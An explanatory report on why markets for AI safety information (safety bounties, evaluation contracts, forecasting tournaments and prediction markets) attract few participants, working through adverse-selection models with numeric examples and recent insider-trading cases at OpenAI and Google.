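# Adverse selection and thin participation in markets for AI safety information

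## What is AI safety information, and who trades in it?

AI safety information is evidence about what an AI system can do, how it fails, or how well its developer manages the risk. The companies that build the systems hold most of it. Outsiders who want such evidence, or who have found some, can turn to a few institutions where people exchange money for information: bounties for reported flaws, testing contracts, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. These often suffer from thin participation, meaning that too few people take part for the price, forecast or report to be very informative. One explanation from economics is that when one side of a deal knows much more than the other, the less-informed side has reason to stay away, and the market can shrink or disappear. There are also several simpler, competing explanations.

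*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a published report to OpenAI's bug bounty, describes one such lopsided deal. During ordinary use, ChatGPT produced what looked like another user's medical records. Uzonyi reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programmes. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. A follow-up was marked as a duplicate of earlier submissions, but Uzonyi does not say whose. After a further, more urgent report, OpenAI reopened the case and said that a wider internal review had validated the underlying technical issue. It rated the issue critical and paid $2,000.

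Uzonyi says the evidence did not change between the refusal and the payment. A language model can invent a patient file that outsiders cannot tell from a leaked one, and only OpenAI's internal records could show which this was. Uzonyi treats the data as genuine, but OpenAI did not confirm that. This account comes from one interested party and is pieced together from the platform's activity log, but the information problem exists whoever was right. Uzonyi knew what had appeared on the screen, while OpenAI could find out whether its systems had leaked data, knew what others had reported before, and decided what it would pay for.

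### Why the information is hard to sell

A report of a single flaw is the smallest unit of AI safety information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. The definition is deliberately broad, covering failures that have not yet hurt anyone and failures that involve no attacker. AI safety information also includes measurements of capability, forecasts of when a capability will arrive, and evidence on whether a company follows its own safety rules.

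A buyer usually cannot tell what AI safety information is worth before checking it, and checking costs money. This problem can be severe in software security. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes machine-written reports overwhelming security teams and hiding a genuine and valuable flaw.

The other difficulty is that information can be copied. A seller has to show the buyer the information so that the buyer can judge it. Once a developer has seen a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), it already has what it would be paying for, and the seller must trust it to pay. Developers also worry about other developers copying from them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding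 up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's fear of copying may have been sincere, but readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

### Four ways to pay for it

A safety bounty is a posted reward for reporting a safety flaw in an AI system. Rethink Priorities' 2023 study *AI Safety Bounties* took the idea from the bug bounties that software firms have long run. Members of the public or approved researchers try to make a model misbehave, and the organiser pays them for each issue found instead of paying a salary. Usually the developer pays, writes the rules and judges the entries. OpenAI (2026), for example, rewards attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent,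 if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks from that public programme and decides on some unlisted flaws case by case.

The finder of a flaw knows its details, but the developer knows which flaws it has already found and which it will accept, and the finder can't easily guess what it will accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among those that did, the in-scope rate was 71% for prompt injection (the planted-text attack) and 27% for jailbreaking.

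Under an evaluation contract, an outside body tests a developer's model or reviews its practices and supplies the findings. Any fee is for completing the agreed work, whether or not the evaluator finds anything alarming. The company under review often chooses and pays its reviewer, but donations fund METR, while developers give it access to their models and the computing credit to run them. On most matters the developer knows far more than the evaluator, whose advantage lies in skill and in what the tests reveal. The developer also has a large say in what the evaluator learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

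A forecasting tournament asks entrants to state probabilities for future events. A sponsor puts up the prizes and awards them using a scoring rule, a formula that pays according to the stated probability and what happened. One common rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% takes a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect an average penalty of 0.16 by saying so, against 0.20 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. US intelligence agencies tried tournaments early on for tracking geopolitical risks, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) recounts. The best-informed party may be an entrant who works at an AI company. The sponsor has no reason to object, since the prizes are meant to draw out knowledge. Other entrants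 may object strongly, because they are competing for the same fixed pot.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. The losers pay the winners, so the market needs no sponsor, and any trader can supply information. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, calls these "information markets", according to Asterisk, though sports betting makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the two largest. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model has a 50% chance of shipping by June and buys the contract at 30 cents, expecting to make 20 cents on average. If the seller works at the developer and knows that the launch has slipped to August, the outsider will lose the 30 cents.

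| Institution | Who pays | Who supplies | What triggers payment | Who knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bounty | Usually the developer | Outside researchers | The developer accepts a report | The finder, about the flaw; the developer, about what it has already found and will accept |
| Evaluation contract | Often the developer, sometimes donors | The evaluator | Completion of agreed work, where there is a fee | The developer, on most things |
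| Forecasting tournament | A sponsor | Forecasters | The question resolves and the scoring rule applies | Any entrant with inside knowledge |
| Prediction market | Losing traders | All traders | The event happens, or the deadline passes | An insider, who may be the other trader |

In this report, an insider is someone with non-public knowledge from working at or for the developer. An informed outsider has no such connection but has useful safety information, or could acquire it by spending time or money. In a bounty, each side knows something the other doesn't, and in a prediction market the developer may not trade as a company at all, so we can't assume that the developer always knows more than the other side.

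### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when a trade attracts mainly those whose private knowledge makes it a bad deal for the other side. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account, using the example of second-hand cars ("lemons" is American slang for bad ones). Suppose each car is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good their car is, so all cars must sell at one price.

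At a price of $1,500, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The cars still on offer are worth $750 on average to their owners and $1,125 to a buyer, who therefore will not pay $1,500. If the price drops to $1,125, the best of the remaining cars leave the market too, and the average car is then worth about $563 to its owner and $844 to a buyer. Each further cut drives out the best cars still on sale. No cars sell at any price, because at any price *p* up to $2,000 the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Above $2,000 every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only $1,500 to a buyer.

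The market collapses because owners know more than buyers. If both knew equally little, the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit both. The collapse therefore costs the two sides an average of $500 a car in lost gains. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, trade would continue despite the gap in knowledge. This matters for AI safety because knowledge of a flaw may be worth far more to the developer than to the person who found it, and a large enough difference can sustain trade even when buyers are badly informed.

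The argument applies imperfectly to the four institutions. It fits prediction markets best, since a trader there faces an unknown counterparty at a single posted price. Bounties differ because the developer inspects reports before paying for them. Worthless reports therefore waste more staff time than reward money, and they also make honest reporters wait longer. The researcher can also be in the buyer's position, spending weeks of work for a chance of a reward. A developer whose own staff have already found most of the easy flaws knows that this chance is poor. A researcher who cannot tell that developer's model from one with many flaws left to find will expect less from both, and may examine neither.

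Moral hazard concerns hidden behaviour after a deal, whereas adverse selection concerns hidden knowledge before it. Health insurance has both. Akerlof illustrated adverse selection by observing that as premiums rise, the people who still buy are those increasingly sure that they will need the cover. He cited a 1956 American survey in which hospital insurance reached 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Moral hazard arises when insured people take less care because someone else will pay the bill, although Akerlof noted that some writers have used the term loosely enough to cover both problems. In an evaluation contract, adverse selection occurs when a developer agrees to outside testing only for models it already knows will pass, and moral hazard occurs when an evaluator takes the fee and tests carelessly. Watching the evaluator more closely would help with the careless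 testing but would not change which models the developer submits.

### Other reasons to stay away

Thin participation may reflect low pay rather than adverse selection. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that traditional bug bounties drew roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. If a similar ratio held for AI, programmes with few participants might simply be offering little prize money. However, the estimate comes from software security and counts participants rather than useful reports.

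Long waits for an answer could have the same effect, whatever the reward. Earlier studies reviewed by Piao and colleagues repeatedly found that bug hunters were frustrated by slow replies, disputes over severity and too little feedback. In AI the wait can be indefinite. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

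Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress legal risk most in explaining thin participation. Probing a model for harmful output breaks the developer's usage policy, and the safe-harbour clauses that protect security researchers from legal action may not cover jailbreaks. Researchers who enter a bounty for the most dangerous topics must often sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Both work in the field and have reported problems themselves, so they are arguing as advocates, but Brundage and colleagues also call for safe harbours in their work on audits.

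Some programmes also admit only the people they choose. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its bounty for biological risks would become an ongoing private programme. Others are open in principle but hard to find. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw.

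Finally, there may be few people with the skill. Brundage and colleagues list growth in the number of audit providers among the field's most urgent challenges. In software security, the rewards are concentrated at the top, and 22 hackers on the HackerOne platform had each earned more than $1 million by 2022, according to Rethink Priorities. A shortage of skilled people would keep participation thin even if pay, law and access posed no obstacle, at least until more people had trained.

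These explanations are hard to distinguish from adverse selection by counting participants, or even by looking at who remains. Low pay also drives away the best researchers, because they have the best alternatives, so a market full of poor reports fits either explanation. A secret grading rubric both inconveniences researchers and withholds information from them. Changing what people know while keeping everything else the same would provide better evidence. If a developer published its list of known flaws and its grading rules without changing the reward or legal terms, and skilled researchers then joined, the lack of information had been keeping them out. If they joined only after the developer raised the reward or dropped the confidentiality agreement, one of the other explanations would account for most of their earlier absence.

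## Why does a better-informed party drive others out of a market?

Akerlof's car buyers face a single price and trade once. In a prediction market, people trade repeatedly, any of them may know more than the others, and each trade gives the others a clue about what the trader knows. Economists worked out the consequences in the early 1980s, mostly for company shares. Their models also apply, with little change, to a contract that pays $1 if an event happens.

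### Where the spread comes from

A market maker is a person or program that always offers to buy and sell, so that others can trade immediately. It sells contracts for slightly more than it pays for them, and the difference is the spread. Part of the spread covers running costs and the risk that contracts it holds will lose value. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a spread would remain even if those costs were zero, because some customers know more than the market maker.

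Suppose market makers think the event has a 50% chance. Traders arrive one at a time, anonymously, and each buys or sells one contract. A share *m* of them are insiders who know whether the event will happen, and they buy if it will and sell if it won't. The rest are uninformed. They trade for other reasons, such as hedging or enjoyment, and are as likely to buy as to sell. Competition among market makers pushes each price to the point where they break even.

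If *m* = 20%, then 20 of every 100 traders are insiders. If the event is going to happen, all 20 insiders and half of the 80 uninformed traders want to buy, which makes 60 buyers. If it isn't, only the 40 uninformed traders want to buy. The two cases were equally likely to begin with, so when someone asks to buy, the chance of the event rises to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. A market maker who sells for less than 60 cents therefore loses money on average, and one who charges more loses the customer to a competitor. By the same reasoning, a market maker pays 40 cents to someone who wants to sell.

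For any *m*, the chance that the next trader wants to buy is (1 + *m*)/2 if the event will happen and (1 − *m*)/2 if it won't. With even odds at the start, these are also the prices at which a trader can buy and sell, so the spread is simply *m*. If the starting chance is *p* instead of one half, Bayes' rule gives:

buying price = *p*(1 + *m*) / (1 − *m* + 2*mp*)

selling price = *p*(1 − *m*) / (1 + *m* − 2*mp*)

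Many AI safety questions concern unlikely events, for which the spread is large relative to the contract's value. With *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.3, the buying price is 0.065/0.73, or about 8.9 cents, and the selling price is about 2.8 cents. Someone who wants protection against the event pays 78% more than the 5 cents the contract is worth on public information. At even odds, the same share of insiders would raise the buying price only 30% above the contract's value.

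These figures are for insiders who know the answer for certain. Glosten and Milgrom proved that the spread narrows as insiders' information gets worse, and for AI the quality of that information must vary greatly from question to question. An employee may know next month's launch date, but nobody at the company knows whether its models will cause a disaster within five years. Adverse selection should therefore be worst in markets on a developer's own plans and results.

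### How one more insider can empty a market

An uninformed trader loses half the spread, on average, each time they trade. They accept this only if they benefit from trading in some other way, and that benefit will vary from person to person. Suppose there are 90 potential uninformed traders, their private benefit from a trade ranges evenly from 0 to 20 cents, and each leaves when half the spread exceeds their own benefit. The starting chance is again 50%.

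If ten insiders join, they make up 10 of 100 traders before anyone leaves, so the spread is 10 cents and half of it is 5 cents. A quarter of the uninformed traders value trading at less than that and leave, which cuts their average number from 90 to 67.5. Insiders are now 10 of 77.5 traders, or 12.9%, so half the spread rises to 6.5 cents and only 61 uninformed traders stay. Each departure makes trading more expensive for those who remain, but fewer leave each time, and the market settles with about 56 uninformed traders and a spread of about 15 cents.

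The resting point comes from two conditions. If *N* uninformed traders remain alongside *I* insiders, the insiders' share is *m* = *I*/(*I* + *N*). Half the spread is 50*m* cents, so a fraction 50*m*/20 = 2.5*m* of the original 90 have left, and *N* = 90(1 − 2.5*m*). Substituting for *m* and rearranging gives

*N*² − (90 − *I*)*N* + 135*I* = 0.

With ten insiders, the equation is *N*² − 80*N* + 1,350 = 0, and its larger solution is 55.8. With eleven, the larger solution is 48.2. With twelve, the equation becomes *N*² − 78*N* + 1,620 = 0, which has no real solution because 78² (6,084) is less than 4 × 1,620 (6,480). Any number of uninformed traders then produces a spread too wide to keep them all. Starting from 90, their number falls to about 64, then 54, then 49, stays close to 40 for several rounds, and then drops quickly to zero.

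| Insiders | Spread | Uninformed traders who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cents | 90 |
| 5 | 6.2 cents | 76 |
| 10 | 15.2 cents | 56 |
| 11 | 18.6 cents | 48 |
| 12 | No workable spread | 0 |

With ten insiders, the smaller solution is about 24 uninformed traders, and a market that starts with fewer unravels. If only the 20 keenest turn up, insiders are a third of the market, half the spread is 16.7 cents, and only 15 of the 20 find it worth staying. So a market that could have supported 56 uninformed traders can fail because too few came at the start, and an observer could not tell it from one that could never have supported any.

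The numbers in this example are invented, but the market also closes abruptly in the original model. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, a share is worth either $1 or $11, and uninformed traders differ in how much they want it. If 30% of traders are insiders and the chance of the higher value is, for instance, 10%, their equation gives no price at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss. Such a price still exists at even odds, so the market breaks down first when the higher value is unlikely.

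Once such a market closes, it tends to stay closed. Trading puts insiders' knowledge into the price, so when trading stops, the knowledge gap that closed the market remains until the insiders leave or the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom suggested letting the market maker lose money on some trades and earn it back on others, though competition normally prevents this. A sponsor could also keep the market open by covering the losses, for example by subsidising a market maker.

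Glosten and Milgrom assumed that the market maker knows how many insiders to expect. In practice it has to guess, and its guess sets the spread. In this example, if it wrongly believed that twelve insiders were present, it would set a spread so wide that nobody traded, even if there were no insiders. It would normally correct such a mistake by observing trades, but here there would be none to observe. A false rumour of insider trading could therefore reduce participation as much as a well-founded reputation for it.

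### Why small markets are expensive to trade in

Traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model buy or sell one contract at a time. When an insider can choose the size of an order, that size can reveal what the insider knows. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider whose order reaches the market makers combined with the random orders of uninformed traders. The market makers see only the total, so the uninformed orders give the insider what Kyle called "camouflage".

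Let *s* be the uncertainty about the security's value (the standard deviation, in cents) and *n* the typical size of the net uninformed order. Kyle found that each contract bought moves the price by *s*/(2*n*) cents. When there is less uninformed volume, any given order is more likely to have come from the insider, so it moves the price more.

With *s* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, buying 1,000 contracts raises the price by 5 cents. An insider who knows that the security is worth 10 cents more than its price does best by buying 1,000, and makes an average of 5 cents on each, or $50. If uninformed volume is only 100, the insider buys 100 and makes $5. Meanwhile an ordinary customer who still wanted 1,000 contracts would push the price up by 50 cents instead of 5. (Kyle's security can take any value, so for a $1 contract these figures are only a rough guide.)

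In Kyle's model, a smaller market's price is no less accurate. Half of the insider's information gets into the price after one round of trading regardless of how much uninformed trading there is, because the insider trades less when there is less of it to hide behind. But a smaller market does reduce the reward for being informed. An insider already has the knowledge and will trade for a $5 profit. An outsider who would need to spend $20 worth of time to learn the same thing will do so only in the larger market. A thin market can therefore keep the insider and lose the researchers whose knowledge a sponsor most wants.

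### When an offer to bet is a warning

In these models the uninformed traders keep the market going. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved that nobody trades when private information is the only reason to trade. If someone offers a bet only because they expect to win it, the offer is evidence that the other side will lose.

In their worked example of this reasoning, Ann and Ben are considering a $1 bet on an event, with Ann betting that it will happen. The evidence can take five values.

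| Evidence | How often it occurs | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the evidence is 1–2, 3–4 or 5, and Ben only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. Suppose the evidence is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely, so she is willing to bet on it. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely, so he is willing to bet against it.

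But Ben would refuse if he saw a 1. So if Ann knew that the evidence was 1 or 2, and Ben accepted, she could infer that it was 2 and that she would probably lose, so she should refuse. Similarly, Ann would refuse if she saw a 5, so Ben should refuse when he knows only that the evidence is 4 or 5. In the original case, Ann knows that the evidence is 3 or 4. Ben would have refused at 4, so if he accepts, it must be 3, where the odds are even. Ben can reason the same way. Neither expects to gain anything, so any dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

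The theorem has four assumptions. The traders have already made every deal that would benefit them all, so nobody still needs to hedge. Nobody enjoys risk. The traders agree about how to read new evidence, although they may have started with different views of how likely the event was. Finally, their willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the others are willing, knows that the others know this, and so on.

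Real prediction markets break all of these assumptions, which is why people trade in them. The first two probably matter most. Sports betting survives because people enjoy it, but a contract on whether a developer will report a serious incident is less fun, and few people have a financial position that it would protect. The failure of the third assumption is more promising, because people disagree deeply about what a given test result implies about danger, and such disagreement can sustain trade between people who are otherwise rational.

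### Who would pay to find out?

An informed outsider has to decide whether learning more is worth the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that a price cannot consistently reflect everything anyone knows. If it did, people could learn it all from the price for free, and nobody would pay to do research. But if nobody did research, the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by doing some. The market can settle only where the price is wrong by just enough to repay those who do the research.

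They calculated how wrong the price is in one standard case. Let *c* be the cost of becoming informed, *a* a measure of traders' dislike of risk, and *r* the variation in the outcome that research can reveal divided by the variation that it can't. As long as some traders choose to become informed and others don't, the share of the revealable variation missing from the price is (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*r*. With *r* = 1 and *ac* = 0.05, about 11% is missing, rising to about 49% if research costs four times as much.

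The amount of random trading does not appear in the formula. More random trading makes the price noisier, which makes research more profitable and attracts more informed traders until the price is as accurate as before. On this account, a sponsor can make the forecast much more accurate by making research cheaper, but not by making it easier to hide.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, everyone can buy the same information at the same cost. Outsiders do worse when insiders get better information for free. Suppose an outsider's research raises their estimate of an event from 50% to 70%. If 20% of traders are insiders, the buying price in Glosten and Milgrom's model is 60 cents, and the research earns an average of 10 cents a contract. If 40% are insiders, the price is 70 cents and the same research earns nothing. When outsiders stop researching as a result, that is a loss for AI safety even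 if the market stays open, because they might have found something that nobody at the developer knew.

Trading can also be thin simply because people hold similar beliefs and have little to bet on. Grossman and Stiglitz expected this both when almost everyone is informed and when almost nobody is.

### Insiders also make prices more accurate

Although insiders widen spreads, the market maker also learns from each trade. In the example with 20% insiders, once someone has bought at 60 cents, the market maker's estimate is 60% and the next buyer pays 69 cents. If the event will happen, and uninformed traders keep trading regardless of cost, the estimate passes 95% after 40 trades on average. With 10% insiders, it takes 150. Glosten and Milgrom found that, when insiders are few, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread at any given estimate but cuts the time the market maker needs to learn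 what they know to a quarter. Having more insiders therefore makes spreads wider at first but narrower later.

When a contract depends on a single fact, the market maker has nothing left to learn once the price reflects that fact. If the underlying value keeps changing, there is always more to learn. Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, showed that in this case the share of informed traders has no long-run effect on the spread, because two effects cancel exactly in the model. When only 1% of traders are informed, an order rarely contains information, but the market maker's estimate is also badly out of date, so an informed order corrects a large error. When many are informed, each order is more likely to contain information, but the error it corrects is small.

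This offers only limited reassurance, because a sudden influx of insiders still widens the spread at first. Roşu's model assumes that uninformed traders are always willing to trade, which rules out their leaving before the spread narrows again. A contract with a deadline may also expire before the long-run effect appears.

Market makers can even do better as the informed share of their customers rises, according to a simulation in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) trained four types of automated market maker by trial and error and varied the informed share. In a calm market, the four types together lost an average of 1.18 units of wealth when 1% of customers were informed and gained 14.92 when 90% were. In a volatile market, they lost 7.95 at 1% and gained 12.82 at 100%, but the results in between were erratic, with a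 gain of only 2.69 at 99%. Informed customers kept prices closer to the true value. When few customers were informed, prices drifted far from it and then abruptly returned while market makers had large holdings.

The result depends heavily on what "informed" means in the simulation. Informed customers trade more in the profitable direction when the price is wrong, but they trade just as often as uninformed ones when the price is right. So even when all customers are informed, market makers still have plenty of customers who pay the spread without any advantage. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, an insider trades only at a profit, and if every trader were an insider, the market maker would have to charge the full dollar. The simulation's uninformed customers also never leave for good, because they trade less when the spread is wide and return when it narrows.

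Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin acknowledge that they have not closely matched their market to real trading data, and note that Barucci and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a model in which market makers quote around an externally set price. The simulation is good evidence that informed trading need not ruin market makers. It provides much less evidence about whether their customers will stay, which is what matters for thin participation.

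### The assumptions that decide the result

The most important assumption is that uninformed traders can walk away. Glosten and Milgrom proved that if these traders will trade at any price, adverse selection cannot close the market, because the market maker can always raise the price enough to cover losses to insiders. The market in the exit example collapses only because its uninformed traders leave when trading becomes too expensive. The outcome also depends on whether market makers must break even on every trade, whether insiders stay away when they have no advantage, and whether trading lasts long enough for others to learn what the insiders know.

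A contract on a model's launch date does badly on most of these. People who trade for amusement can easily find another contract, an insider may know the launch date, and there may be few trades before the deadline. A contract on AI capabilities in 2030 is closer to Roşu's case, since public news keeps changing the odds and no one knows the answer yet. The theory therefore predicts much less trouble for the second kind of contract than for the first, and evidence from one kind should not be used to judge the other.

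A wide spread on its own wouldn't settle the matter. Feys (2025), in *Axiomatic Market Making*, started from eight general conditions on how a market maker should set prices, together with some assumptions about its costs, and derived a formula in which half the spread equals

*v*(*k*/*t* + *h* × *m*).

Here *v* is the variance of the market maker's estimate, *k* the cost of holding contracts, *t* the rate at which trades arrive, *h* the cost of dealing with insiders and *m* their share. If trades arrive half as often, the first term doubles, even with no insiders. Either term can stop trading by making the spread wider than the keenest customer will accept. So thin trading may be the cause of a wide spread, rather than the result of insiders widening it. The formula assumes that competition keeps market makers at break-even. The spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model scales differently with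 uncertainty, but it has the same two separate causes.

The price movement after a trade helps to separate adverse selection from the market maker's other costs. A price that rises because the buyer may know something has no tendency to fall back, while a rise that only covers the market maker's costs tends to reverse. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out a way to measure the difference. Suppose a trader buys at 52 cents when the midpoint between the two quoted prices is 50, and a minute later the midpoint is 53. The trader appeared to pay a spread of 4 cents (twice the gap between 52 and 50), but the market maker actually lost 2 cents (twice the gap between 53 and 52), so adverse selection accounts for 6 cents.

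Dalen also warns that the average spread can fall while slow traders do worse. Automated market makers may quote very close buying and selling prices on an inflation figure all week, but in the seconds after its release the fastest participants take the profitable trades and leave the bad ones to everyone else. Dalen has so far shown this only in synthetic markets designed to allow it. Roşu describes similar evidence from real markets. Collin-Dufresne and Fos found that spreads were narrower when insiders were trading, and attributed this to insiders choosing moments when many uninformed traders were active, as Kyle's account of camouflage would predict. A narrow spread therefore does not prove that insiders are absent.

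### What carries over to bounties and contracts

A safety bounty has no market maker or quoted price, so the formulas for the spread don't apply, but the decision to take part is similar. Suppose a bounty pays $2,000 and a serious attempt takes $500 worth of a researcher's time, so an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 25%. Suppose also that the chance is 40% for the half of developers with many flaws left to find and 10% for the half with few. A researcher who can't tell them apart faces an average chance of 25%. If developers with few flaws left are even slightly more likely to open a bounty, the average falls below 25% and researchers avoid all bounties, including those from developers with many flaws left.

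The spiral mostly doesn't carry over to bounties. An uninformed trader who leaves a prediction market worsens the terms for those who remain, but when a researcher leaves a bounty, the others have more flaws left to find and less risk that someone has already reported theirs. Participation should therefore settle at a low level instead of collapsing. A spiral could still begin in the quality of reports. If slow replies drive away the best researchers first, the remaining reports are worse on average, and the developer has less reason to read them carefully.

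The no-trade theorem doesn't apply either, because both sides can gain from a bounty, unlike a bet. Informed reporters also can't hide among uninformed ones, since the developer sees each report separately. But Grossman and Stiglitz's argument applies fairly directly. Once someone discloses a flaw, everyone else can get the information for free, so people will search for flaws only if they expect to be paid before disclosure.

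Under an evaluation contract, the people who rely on the report are in the position of the uninformed trader. If they suspect that the developer submitted only models it expected to pass, they will give less weight to a good result. A developer with a safe model then gains less from paying for a test and may forgo it, much as the owner of a good car keeps it off the market in Akerlof's model. How many developers forgo testing depends on what readers infer about those that decline it, which is the subject of the theory of voluntary disclosure.

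## Have AI company insiders traded in prediction markets, and who lost?

In theory, adverse selection should be worst in markets on an AI developer's own plans. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with doing the same. The known and suspected trades at the two companies concerned product launches, personnel and search rankings, not AI safety. Larger studies of trading records show who loses money in prediction markets, but they can't reliably distinguish insiders from people who are merely well informed.

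### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know what the bets were about, how much the employee made or who lost to them.

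Wired also drew on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under a wallet address, without the owner's name. Unusual Whales looked for suspicious combinations of features such as a wallet's age, trading history and bet size. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. These included bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

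Two days after Sam Altman was removed as CEO in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, bets on the right outcome from 13 new wallets totaled $309,486.

These flags are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove insider trading. An outsider who spots a public clue and opens an account to bet on it looks much the same as an employee. One person can own several wallets, so 13 wallets need not mean 13 people. New wallets that bet heavily on the wrong outcome also attract less attention. Some traders may be copying others, since ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) warns that high-frequency traders can spot likely insiders in the public record and follow them. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that no statistical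 method can establish whether a particular trader had non-public information. That takes other evidence, such as a record of which files an employee opened.

When insiders are rare, even an accurate screen for insider trading will mostly flag other people. Suppose insiders hold 100 of 100,000 positions, and a screen catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 1,089 positions, and 92% of those belong to people with no inside knowledge. A confirmed dismissal at OpenAI supports Unusual Whales' analysis, but OpenAI has not said whether the dismissed employee owned any of the 60 wallets.

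### The Google prosecution

The Google case is better documented. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege in their press release, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool and then bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

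The bets were on what people search for on Google. One was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. The closest link to AI is an earlier bet described in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a blog post Dubach wrote before the charges. He says the same wallet made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. The prosecutors' press release doesn't mention that bet.

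Spagnuolo's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 2 September 2026, the latest reported step in the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes Wired's account of their arguments. The lawyers do not outright deny that he profited from internal information. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a kind of financial contract covered by US commodities law, that US law doesn't apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

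A similar case may settle the first argument sooner. Prosecutors accuse a US soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, got permission to oppose his attempt to have the charges dismissed, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. By early December he was due to stand trial, and whether such bets are swaps was still unresolved, according to Tupikova (2026), *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

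The argument about commercial value matters more for AI safety. Mitts and Ofir explain in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that wire fraud requires the information to have had commercial value to whoever it was taken from. A developer might badly want to keep a worrying test result private even if it couldn't sell the result or use it in a product. If a court read "commercial value" narrowly, the wire fraud law could fail to cover bets on such a result.

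### Who loses money

On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, a "maker" posts an offer and a "taker" accepts it. Anyone can be a maker, and most are not professional firms. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, leaving out those with less than $1,000 of trading. The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers, after fees.

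These averages give each purchase in the data equal weight, however much money was staked, and cheap contracts pull them down, so they don't mean that takers lost almost a third of their money. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, while one that costs 95 cents and wins 98% of the time gains only about 3%. Before fees, Kalshi's traders as a group lose nothing, because every dollar one side loses goes to the other.

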